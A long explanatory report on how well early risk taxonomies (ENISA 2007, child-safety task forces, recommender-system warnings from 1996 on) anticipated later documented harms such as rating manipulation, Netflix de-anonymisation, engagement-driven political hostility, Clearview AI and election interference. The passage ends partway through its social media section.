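# How well early risk taxonomies anticipated the harms of social media, recommender systems, self-driving cars and language models

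## What a risk taxonomy is and how its foresight can be scored

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a technology could cause harm. Experts usually write one before most of the harm has occurred, so it is also a forecast that anyone can check years later. An early one for social media is *Security Issues and Recommendations for Online Social Networks* (2007), which ENISA, the European Union's network security agency, published when MySpace was the most visited website in the United States. It lists 15 threats, including face recognition, but none related to elections.

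Experts drew up similar lists for recommender systems (software that chooses which films, products or posts to show people), for self-driving cars, and for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. All of these have since caused documented harm, which can be compared with what the experts predicted. The comparison matters for AI safety today because developers and regulators decide which dangers to assess using rules based on lists of this kind.

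### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and a risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. If a social network stores millions of labelled photographs, the photographs are a hazard. A harm occurs if a stalker uses them to match a woman's anonymous dating profile to her page on a company website and turns up at her office.

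Authorities disagree about what counts as harm. ISO/IEC's definition covers injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. The 2021 risk lexicon from OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, uses a wider definition that includes mental, social and economic effects. For AI, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties". Under the ISO/IEC definition, a campaign to deceive voters causes harm only if it injures someone or damages property or the environment. This report uses the wider sense, but it counts a harm as documented only if an official inquiry, a court finding, a recall, a peer-reviewed study or a well-sourced incident record establishes it, and it labels allegations as such.

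The ISO/IEC guide limits the word "safe" to protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", and notes that the public tends to misunderstand it as protection from all hazards. In the guide's procedure, a designer works out who will use the product, how they will use it and how they might foreseeably misuse it, then identifies each hazard, estimates the risk from each, and reduces any risk that is too high. The completeness of the list matters so much because the designer can't estimate the risk from a hazard that nobody identified. A product can go through the whole procedure, come out safe in the guide's sense, and still injure people in a way that no one had thought of.

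### Who writes the lists, and for whom

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of AI risk taxonomies. By March 2026 it held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Fifty-nine of the documents are research papers, including 26 preprints, and the other 15 are reports. Only five of the 74 appeared before 2021, so few are old enough to test.

Most of these writers address other specialists. Abercrombie and colleagues tabulated 14 earlier taxonomies by intended audience. The audiences included policymakers, developers, industry and "the AI community", and only one taxonomy was for the general public. They also observe that taxonomies tend to reflect the goals and biases of the people who make them. That seems right, and it is a reason to consider who made each list, since a security agency, for example, will look for security threats.

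People use risk taxonomies in several ways. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) stresses the common vocabulary they provide for reporting and fixing failures, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) adds that they help practitioners decide what to work on first. Slattery and colleagues recommend their own 24 subdomains of risk as a checklist for design reviews and as a structure for audits. This last use depends most on completeness, but the average document in their collection touches on 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest touches on 20. Abercrombie and colleagues quote a United Nations advisory body on AI that called the attempt to list all AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". Users of a checklist still want to know roughly how much is missing from it.

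### Four grades and three numbers

To score a taxonomy's foresight, one checks the early list for each harm that later occurred. Suppose experts list 12 risks of a new technology, and ten years later 10 distinct harms are on record. Each of the 10 harms gets one of four grades.

| Grade | What the early list contained | Harms in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The harm, with its route and seriousness about right | 4 |
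| Underrated | The harm, but with a low rank, or in a much milder or different form | 3 |
| Excluded | An express statement that put the harm outside the authors' scope | 1 |
| Missing | Nothing that covers it, either as an item or as a stated exclusion | 2 |

Coverage is the share of later documented harms that the list contained. Strict coverage counts only the named harms, so it is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Lenient coverage adds the underrated ones, which makes 7 out of 10, or 70%. The third number runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the list and asks how many of its items later produced documented harm. If 6 of the 12 did, the realised share is 50%. (Seven harms were on the list in some form and only six items produced any, so at least one item must account for two harms.)

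A taxonomy's foresight can be scored with two measures from information retrieval: recall, the share of later harms that it listed, and precision, the share of its listed risks that came true. A very long list may cover nearly every later harm but have low precision because most of its risks never occur. A short, cautious list may have perfect precision and still omit most of the harms that occurred.

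The excluded harm stays in the denominator because coverage measures how useful the list was to someone relying on it, and a company that uses the list as its checklist is as exposed to an excluded harm as to a missing one. This choice is debatable, since authors who announce that they will leave a harm out have not failed to foresee it. The separate grade for excluded harms records that difference. Leaving the excluded harm out of the calculation would raise strict coverage to 4 out of 9, or 44%.

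Conservation biologists have already measured something close to a realised share. They run annual "horizon scans" for emerging issues, good or bad, that could affect biodiversity. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that five of the 15 issues in the 2009 global scan had become major global issues a decade later, and another six had grown in importance. The share is 33% if only the major issues count as successes and 73% if the other six count too, so the result depends heavily on the definition of success. Sutherland, the first author of the original scan, was also first author of the ten-year review. There is no matching figure for coverage, so the result doesn't show which conservation problems the 2009 scan missed.

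The grades below for the four technologies are judgements made for this report, and another reader could grade some harms differently. Small differences between lists mean little, because strict coverage is calculated from only ten harms and changing one grade from underrated to named shifts it by ten percentage points.

### Four traps

The easiest way for a taxonomy to score well is to be vague. A taxonomy with the single entry "harm to people or society" would have 100% coverage and a realised share of 100%, but it would be useless. Real taxonomies have milder versions of this problem. Slattery and colleagues had to set some entries aside as too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". If ENISA's experts had included that entry in 2007, a generous grader could now credit them with foreseeing election interference, even though engineers at a social network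 could not have acted on it.

A taxonomy's score also depends on the level of detail at which it is judged. Abercrombie and colleagues sort harms into nine broad types and 69 specific harms, and they expect future additions to come mostly at the specific level. Anyone who scores their list by type will therefore probably find it close to complete for years, whichever harms occur. To count as foresight, an entry has to name a harm and explain how it would come about, so that someone reading it on the day it appeared could have told what to watch for.

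Vague warnings seem more precise in hindsight. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) point out in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that failures nobody has yet observed are hard to foresee, even when they seem predictable afterwards. They read 35 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that in 2020 asked authors to discuss how their work might fail or be misused. One team wrote that its method could do good or harm and that "it really depends on the motivation of the users". That statement would fit a fraudster or a secret police force adopting the method, or anything else a user might do with it, so it predicted none of these outcomes. A fair test of an old warning is to ask which other outcomes its wording would have fit equally well. If it would have fit nearly all of them, it deserves no credit for the one that happened.

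A warning can also look false because people acted on it. ENISA attached 19 recommendations to its 15 threats, including one that networks should let people refuse to have others tag them in photographs. If every network had immediately done this and adopted the paper's suggestions for making faces harder for software to match, and nobody had suffered from face matching as a result, the entry on face recognition would have lowered the realised share even though the warning had prevented harm. The absence of documented harm doesn't show whether a warning was heeded, was a false alarm, or described a harm that is yet to occur. A low realised share is therefore weak evidence against a list until someone has checked what people did in the meantime.

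Prevention also lowers coverage, though less visibly, because a prevented harm disappears from the record against which the list is scored. If the experts' warnings had led someone to prevent two of the four named harms in the invented example, only two of the remaining eight harms would be named, and strict coverage would drop from 40% to 25%.

The score also depends on who compiles the later harms. Two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, accept reports of harm from outsiders, and Abercrombie and colleagues note that their outputs are inconsistent because they define harm differently. AIAAIC's collection, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) puts at more than 2,200 incidents, consists of cases that the media covered, so a slow harm with no newsworthy victim may never enter it. The compiler's decisions about what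 counts as a separate harm also affect the score. If one of the two missing harms in the invented example is split into three, the total rises to 12, strict coverage falls to 33% and lenient coverage falls to 58%, even though neither the world nor the taxonomy has changed.

Even people working from the same definitions disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues had their working group make over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. They expect alpha to rise as they improve the definitions, but never to reach 1. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort risks the way they did.

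The compiler problem is worst when it is circular. Many general AI taxonomies grew out of labelling incidents, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* describes, and taxonomies in turn shape how incidents are labelled. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, for example, builds on a widely cited earlier taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues to count harms in real incidents. That is sensible for its own purpose, but anyone who used such a count to grade the earlier taxonomy would be comparing it partly with itself. A harm that the earlier taxonomy had no category for could easily end up in the nearest available one.

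A scorer can avoid circularity by taking the later harms from sources independent of the early list, such as inquiries, judgments, recalls and studies by people who were investigating the damage and had no stake in the forecast. The scorer records these harms in the investigators' terms before comparing them with the early list. This method does much less to solve the other problems, and it misses harms that no one has documented, though statisticians can sometimes estimate their number from the overlap between independent lists.

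### Naming, ranking and acting

Naming a harm, ranking it correctly and acting on it are separate achievements, often the work of different people. They correspond roughly to the stages in ISO/IEC's procedure, where the designer identifies a hazard, estimates the risk and then reduces it.

Slattery and colleagues' repository names risks without ranking them. They say that it does not capture how likely or how severe each risk is, so a safety team using its 1,725 entries still has to decide where to start. An entry's position in a list does not necessarily show its importance either. Face recognition comes third in ENISA's paper because the paper groups threats by kind and begins with privacy, not because ENISA judged it the third most serious. Where a list does rank its items, the difference between strict and lenient coverage gives some idea of how well the ranking held up, since the underrated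 harms are ones that somebody thought of but misjudged.

The people who write risk taxonomies usually can't act on them. ENISA could only make recommendations to governments, companies and the networks themselves. Timing is also a problem. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a principle from David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology, that no one can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. An early taxonomy is an attempt to foresee that need in time. It can succeed and still change nothing if the people able to alter the product have no reason to do so while it is easy. A harm that happened despite a clear and well-placed warning therefore still counts as named, and responsibility for it lies with those who could have acted on the warning.

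## Recommender systems: warnings from 1996 to 2011 and later findings

Recommender systems are the oldest of the four technologies. Economists, computer scientists and legal scholars published warnings about them from 1996 on. Each covered only a few risks, so grading their foresight means pooling the warnings into one list. This gives the writers generous credit, because no company had the combined list at the time. Most of them were also thinking of software that ranked things quite differently from today's feeds.

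### From predicted ratings to predicted engagement

Resnick and Varian (1997), in *Recommender Systems*, gave the technology its name. They described software that collects people's recommendations, combines them and directs them to others who might want them. A common method was collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, set out a widely used version, which predicts how many stars a user would give a film they haven't rated:

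predicted rating = user's average + Σ(similarity × neighbour's deviation) ÷ Σ(similarity)

The neighbours are up to 20 people who have rated the film and whose past ratings correlate most closely with the user's. A neighbour's deviation is their rating of this film minus their average rating. Suppose Anna gives films 3.5 stars on average. Ben's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with hers, and he gave the film one star more than his average. Carla's have a correlation of 0.4, and she gave it one star less than her average. The top of the fraction is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the bottom is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the software adds 0.33 to Anna's average and predicts 3.8 stars. It then shows her the films with the highest predicted ratings.

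Researchers worked on this prediction problem for a long time. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for improving its film recommendations, and Jannach, Resnick and colleagues (2016) still thought their field defined its problem too narrowly.

Social networks ranked posts by predicting what people would do with them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's algorithm as of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including retweeting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In a simple version of engagement ranking, the software multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a reply has a weight of ten and a like has a weight of one. A post with a 5% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a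 like scores 0.55, while a post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like scores 0.30. The first post ranks higher even if its replies are angry.

In 1997, Resnick and Varian mentioned that GroupLens, a recommender for online discussion groups, already monitored how long its users spent reading. They treated this as one design option among several. Measuring reading time helps with free riding, where people use everyone else's ratings and contribute none of their own, because readers contribute without having to do anything. A system that can measure reading time can also rank posts to increase it, but the only problems Resnick and Varian raised were free riding, planted ratings and privacy.

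The focus on immediate behaviour has lasted. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), all at Google, write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most recommenders of any importance still optimise each user's recommendations for the short term, which significantly limits how much the systems could help users in the long term.

### The warning about like-minded groups

The best-known warning predates the term "recommender system" by a few months. In *Electronic Communities*, first presented in December 1996, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) asked whether the internet would produce a global village or a set of "cyberbalkans". They argued that people can keep up with only a limited number of others. When distance restricts the choice, those contacts are varied because neighbours are. Once search tools and filters remove that restriction, people can give their attention to others who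 share their interests, and local variety gives way to uniformity online.

They turned this into a model in which each person has a type, such as baker or brewer, and a fixed number of contacts. One index measures how similar two people's knowledge is, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical profiles. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors that record how much each person knows about each topic. Another index measures how separate the communities are, from 0 if everyone belongs to all of them to 1 if no two share a member. In an example with twelve people of three types, moving from local to global contact lowers average similarity from 0.77 to 0.27 and raises the separation index from 0.35 to 1.

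Even weak preferences can increase separation. In another example, each person can reach anyone in the world but has only two contacts. Separation is 0.49 if people don't care whom they talk to, and rises to 0.84 if they reserve one contact for their own type.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's warning was conditional, and they wrote that "no single scenario is inevitable". They expected fragmentation only if people's tastes were narrower than the mix they would meet locally. If people wanted variety, the same tools would bring groups together. In politics, they warned that users might "insulate themselves from opposing points of view, and reinforce their biases", and that scattered fringe groups, including militias, could find each other and grow more extreme. They also noted that other people might do the filtering, with or without the user's consent, and gave the example of a customised news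 service that the *New York Times* was about to launch.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took up the concern about like-minded groups in *Republic.com* (2001), and its most familiar name comes from Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011). A person is in a filter bubble when software shows them mostly material they already agree with. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own opinions repeated, whether or not software selects what they hear.

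These writers worried about agreeable content and not about engagement, and the name "recommender" may be part of the reason. In *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (4TU.Ethics and Technology, 2026), Alexandru Mateescu argues that the name made the technology sound like a helpful adviser and drew attention away from its influence over people. But Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson didn't foresee engagement ranking either, although they wrote before the name caught on and worried openly about filters that others control.

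### Planted ratings and exposed viewers

The less famous warnings proved more accurate. Resnick and Varian predicted in 1997 that content owners would generate "mountains of positive recommendations for their own materials" and negative ones for their competitors. In 2004 Lam and Riedl cited two episodes of abuse at Amazon and a continual struggle at eBay, where some users bought good feedback.

Lam and Riedl also measured how much damage a cheat could do. They took about a million ratings by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and added up to 100 fake users. In the more effective of their two attacks, each fake user gave the top mark to 22 target films and rated nearly every other film close to its average, to resemble as many real users as possible. Adding 100 of these fake users, just over 1% of all users, raised the predicted ratings of the target films by 1.3 points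 on the five-point scale. The average number of target films in a user's top 40 recommendations rose from 0.57 to about 11.

An algorithm that compares films instead of people was much harder to fool, and the same attack raised its predictions by less than half a point. More worryingly for operators, their usual check, the average prediction error across the whole site, would not have caught the attacks because it never rose by more than 0.023 points.

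Early writers saw the privacy problem but misjudged it. According to *GroupLens*, the 1994 paper that introduced that system, users could protect themselves by entering ratings under pseudonyms. But in *Privacy Risks in Recommender Systems*, Ramakrishnan, Keller and colleagues (2001) warned that people who rate items in unrelated fields run a risk like the one in statistical databases, where answers about a group can reveal facts about one person.

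Netflix published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, for contestants competing for its prize. It assured the public that "all customer identifying information has been removed" and that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify themselves reliably. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their program takes a few facts about a person's viewing and scores every record in the dataset against them. Rarely rated films count for more, so a match on a film with 100 raters has two and a half times the weight of one with 100,000. The program identifies a record only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

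Eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to single out 99% of the Netflix records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. A colleague could learn that much in conversation. Narayanan and Shmatikov then used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to identify real people behind pseudonymous Netflix records, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

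### What studies of feeds have found

The filter bubble has had much more attention than fake ratings or privacy, but the evidence for it is weaker. YouTube drew the most suspicion, because many people thought its recommendations led viewers step by step to political extremism. Milli and colleagues, reviewing the later research, report that viewers often reached extremist channels through their own subscriptions and through links on other sites. One of these studies, published by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues in 2023, refers to "resentful users" in its title. Its finding suggests that many of these viewers were looking for what they found, though it doesn't rule out that YouTube's algorithm played a part. This is closer to the 1996 picture of scattered fringe groups finding each other than to the idea that recommendations convert moderates.

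*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rest of the earlier evidence. Studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube found little sign of filter bubbles. On Facebook and Instagram, like-minded content was common, but researchers detected no effect on users' attitudes. In the best-known test, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The change altered how much political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms. It had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarization (hostility towards the other party) over periods of up to three months.

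In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to study what engagement ranking shows people. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together. The algorithm's tweets were more partisan than the chronological ones and expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the algorithm's selection expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the algorithm's selection would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological set.

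Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets. They were slightly more likely to want its tweets overall but less likely to want the political tweets it chose, so the mismatch between its choices and their preferences was mainly in political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that participants said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. So giving people what they ask for could narrow what they see, as Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had predicted. The early writers expected people to see too little of their opponents, but engagement ranking did a different kind of damage by showing Twitter's users their opponents, often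 in angry exchanges.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile content still affects how people feel after they finish reading it. They studied 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). After three days of observation, a browser extension rearranged the users' feeds for a week. For some, it pushed down posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. For others, it inserted about 11 more such posts a day.

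Afterwards, people who had seen fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The effects are uncertain, since the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The experiment also doesn't show whether X's own ranking favours such posts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the hostile ones drew no more than moderate political ones. On that evidence, an engagement algorithm could spread hostility mainly by favouring politics in general.

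The field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to testing the real product. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right, but neither switching it on nor switching it off changed affective polarization. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

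Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. The effect of switching the algorithm on was measured in about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. They may not be typical, since 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed.

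### What short experiments can't detect

Critics of social media have a good reply to the null results. An experiment measures the difference between a treated group and a control group, so it misses any effect that is the same in both. If engagement ranking has taught politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, for example, people in the control group read those posts too, even in chronological order, and the comparison doesn't detect the effect. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Facebook and Instagram study, and about their own, since their chronological baseline may include accounts that users found through the algorithm.

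The X experiment gives the objection some direct support. Had Gauthier and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, as the Meta study did, they would have concluded that it had no political effect. Still, the objection shows only that the earlier null results leave the question open, not that the hidden effects are large, and some short-term effects may fade. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, participants' anger changed while they used the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in their emotions in the survey afterwards.

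The filter bubble gets no grade because nobody has established the harm well enough to count it, which doesn't mean the warning was false. The other four harms in the table have enough evidence to grade, though the evidence for the last is a single experiment. Some readers won't regard a shift in opinion as harm, but it counts here because a company's ranking changed people's political views without their asking for it. Compulsive use and the violence in Myanmar belong with the record of social media.

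Strict coverage is 25% (one harm out of four), and lenient coverage is 50%. The two "missing" grades are the most debatable, because Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson expected polarization and mentioned filtering without consent. But their paper gave engineers reason to check only whether users were seeing too narrow a range of material, not whether the ranking favoured anger or one side's activists. A more generous grader could call both harms underrated, which would raise lenient coverage to 100% and leave strict coverage unchanged.

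| Later finding | What the early writers expected | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers and other users plant ratings and buy feedback | Resnick and Varian describe the method and the motive | Named |
| Outsiders can identify Netflix subscribers from "anonymous" ratings | Resnick and Varian raise privacy in general, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn of a different route | Underrated |
| Engagement ranking promotes angry and hostile political posts | Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson expect polarization from too little contact with opponents | Missing |
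| X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions | Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mention filtering without consent, but expect narrower interests | Missing |
| Mixed evidence that feeds confine people to agreeable views | Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, Sunstein and Pariser all warn of it | No grade |

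## Social media: the risk lists of 2007 to 2009 and the later record

Three groups of experts published risk lists for social media between October 2007 and June 2009, so there is no need to pool scattered warnings as there was for recommender systems. The experts foresaw much of the harm users would do to each other. They said far less about harm from the product's design, and none warned that a social network could help people incite mass killing or interfere in an election.

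### Three lists

ENISA's 15 threats come in four groups. Six concern privacy, including the dossiers that strangers can build from saved profiles and the difficulty of deleting an account. Three are versions of older security problems such as spam and worms. Three concern identity: targeted phishing, false friends and fake profiles. The three "social threats" are stalking, bullying and corporate espionage. The contributors came from universities and companies such as Cisco and Hewlett-Packard. They left out threats common to all web applications unless social networks made them worse, and gave identity theft and profiling as examples.

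Much of the paper described harms that were already happening. ENISA could point to real cases or statistics for at least seven of the 15 threats. A worm called Samy had spread to over a million MySpace users within 20 hours, and someone had threatened to publish pictures from Miss New Jersey's profile unless she gave up her crown. Even if a high share of the threats came true, that would therefore be weak evidence of the experts' foresight.

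The second list appeared in the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008). The attorneys general of the US states had asked the group how technology could make children safer online, especially on social networks. Harvard's Berkman Center directed the work, and the members included Facebook, MySpace and Google. The group's research review found that bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the most frequent threats to minors. Sexual predation by adults remained a concern, but young people reported sexual approaches from other minors more often than from adults. The Task Force concluded that a child's psychology and family life predicted risk better than the media the child used.

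Livingstone and Haddon (2009), in *EU Kids Online*, summarised the work of a research network that had catalogued nearly 400 European studies. They sorted risks by whether the child receives content, takes part in contact that adults mostly drive, or acts towards others (conduct). They then divided each of these roles into four themes (commercial, aggressive, sexual and values), which gave a grid of 12 cells. For example, grooming is a sexual contact risk, and giving other children advice about suicide is a conduct risk under "values".

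Livingstone and Haddon also ranked the risks by how many online teenagers had experienced them. About half had given out personal information, four in ten had seen pornography and a third had seen violent or hateful content. One in five or six had been bullied. About one in 11 had gone to meet an online contact in person, which Livingstone and Haddon called the least common risk but arguably the most dangerous.

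Because the ranking was by frequency, it could include only risks that someone had counted. Self-harm and pro-anorexia material were in the grid but not in the ranking. Livingstone and Haddon listed both, along with suicide and addiction, among the risks that researchers had hardly studied. Addiction wasn't in the grid either. In a 2008 survey across the EU, 55% of parents were worried that their child might find information about self-harm, suicide or anorexia, about the same share as worried about online bullying.

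### Eight later harms

The table below lists harms identified by United Nations investigators, an American special counsel, privacy regulators, a coroner, the US Surgeon General and a Los Angeles jury, none of whom had a stake in the risk lists. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) can be used to check whether the table omits a type of harm. It requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks in four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Because Article 34 is itself a list of risks, it is not evidence that any of these harms has occurred.

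| Later harm | ENISA (2007) | Task Force (2008) | Livingstone and Haddon (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying of young people | Named | Named | Named |
| Sexual exploitation of minors | Underrated | Named | Named |
| Harm from content about self-harm | Missing | Underrated | Underrated |
| Compulsive use by young people | Missing | Missing | Underrated |
| Face search on copied photographs (Clearview AI) | Named | Excluded | Excluded |
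| Harvesting of profiles for political use (Cambridge Analytica) | Underrated | Excluded | Excluded |
| Covert foreign interference in an election | Missing | Excluded | Excluded |
| Incitement to mass violence | Missing | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Strict coverage** | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| **Lenient coverage** | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The grades for the Task Force are based on the findings in its executive summary. The second and third lists were explicitly about children, so harms that fall mainly on adults count as excluded. ENISA's stated subject was privacy and security, but its experts also covered bullying, so a reader could reasonably have expected them to mention worse things that people do to each other. A more lenient grader could count ENISA's last two omissions as excluded, which would leave its coverage unchanged.

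On the four harms to young people, Livingstone and Haddon's list scores 50% strict and 100% lenient, the best result of the three lists. Together, the three lists named three of the eight harms and underrated three more, which is 38% strict and 75% lenient. The other two harms, election interference and incitement to mass violence, appeared in none of them. Health misinformation, which comes under public health in Article 34, has no row because the damage it does on social media is hard to separate from the damage it does elsewhere. Adding it would lower each list's strict coverage to 22%.

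The evidence for the first two rows comes from *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, a 2023 advisory from the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy. It cites a review of 36 studies that found a consistent link between bullying on social media and depression in young people. It also describes adults who use the platforms to exploit children sexually or to extort money from them with intimate images. ENISA had warned of stalkers and of strangers who pose as friends, but not of adults who seek out children for sex.

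The clearest official finding on self-harm content came from a London coroner, who concluded in 2022 that 14-year-old Molly Russell had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. The platforms' algorithms had shown her some of this material without her asking for it. Livingstone and Haddon expected children to meet such material through other people, who might persuade them or give them advice. The grade reflects this difference in route and the missing rank. A reader who cares less about the route could count the harm as named, which would raise strict coverage to 38%.

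### Mass violence and elections

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an operation against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove about 725,000 people into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that soldiers had carried out mass killings and gang rapes, and it called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide. The mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet, and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission didn't estimate how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, and asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

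ENISA came closest to this when it called for research into criminal groups, reasoning that a tool for bringing like-minded people together could also help them break the law. Livingstone and Haddon's table had a cell for hateful content, but it dealt with the risk to the child who saw the content, not to the people it was about.

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, reported in 2019 that a company in St Petersburg had run fake American accounts and groups on social media. Facebook traced 470 accounts to the company and estimated that their posts had reached up to 126 million people. Eady and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers with data on what the respondents could have seen on Twitter. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and that exposure had no meaningful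 relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. The documented harm is that a foreign organisation covertly deceived voters, not that it changed the result.

ENISA's paper described most of the method used in the Russian operation. Its entry on fake profiles includes advertisers who pose as a person's friend to sell products, which would be close to the Russian operation if they were promoting a candidate instead. But the paper gave engineers reason to look for slander, phishing and false advertising, and none of its examples involves politics. A reader who thinks ENISA deserves credit for describing the method can grade the harm as underrated, which would raise ENISA's lenient coverage to 63%.

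### Face recognition and Clearview AI

Some apparent successes disappear on a close reading. ENISA's warning about face recognition holds up well.

ENISA noted that in May 2007 Facebook held 1.7 billion photographs and was adding more than 60 million a week, many of them with names attached. No one could compare millions of profiles by eye, but ENISA argued that face recognition would make such comparisons possible. A photograph would then work like a username, linking a person's profiles across sites even if they used different names. In a separate entry, ENISA warned that outsiders could download profiles in bulk and keep them indefinitely, and it recommended that networks restrict bulk downloading.

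Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the people in them. It used them to build a search engine that takes a picture of a face and returns matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. In 2021 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators found that the company had collected more than three billion images, broken Canadian privacy law and engaged in mass surveillance.

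The warning is graded "named" because ENISA specified the photographs, the software, the copying and the resulting loss of anonymity, in wording that would have fitted few other outcomes. But the experts were wrong about the customer. They noted that face recognition had until recently been a tool of police and border guards, and worried that it would spread to private snoops. Clearview was a private company that sold searches to the police. The paper would have prepared a reader for a stalker who identifies a woman from her dating profile, but not for police who arrest the wrong man because a search returned his face.

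The warning also didn't prevent the harm. According to ENISA, Facebook and many other networks already had policies against bulk downloading in 2007. Clearview copied the photographs anyway, and several of the largest platforms sent it cease-and-desist letters only after newspapers exposed it in 2020.

### The quiz app and Cambridge Analytica

At first sight, ENISA also seems to have foreseen the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A researcher offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app that Facebook allowed. The app collected data from about 87 million profiles, which belonged to people who took the quiz and to their friends, who had never seen it. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

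Three of ENISA's threats partly cover this. The entry on dossiers mentions external applications that can access profile information in bulk, but the harms it describes are to individuals, such as losing a job offer or being blackmailed. The entry on secondary data warns that networks and application providers can gather unprecedented amounts of information and use it for targeting or resale, but its examples are advertising and price discrimination. ENISA also lists widgets, the small third-party programs that users added to their profiles, as a way to spread malicious code.

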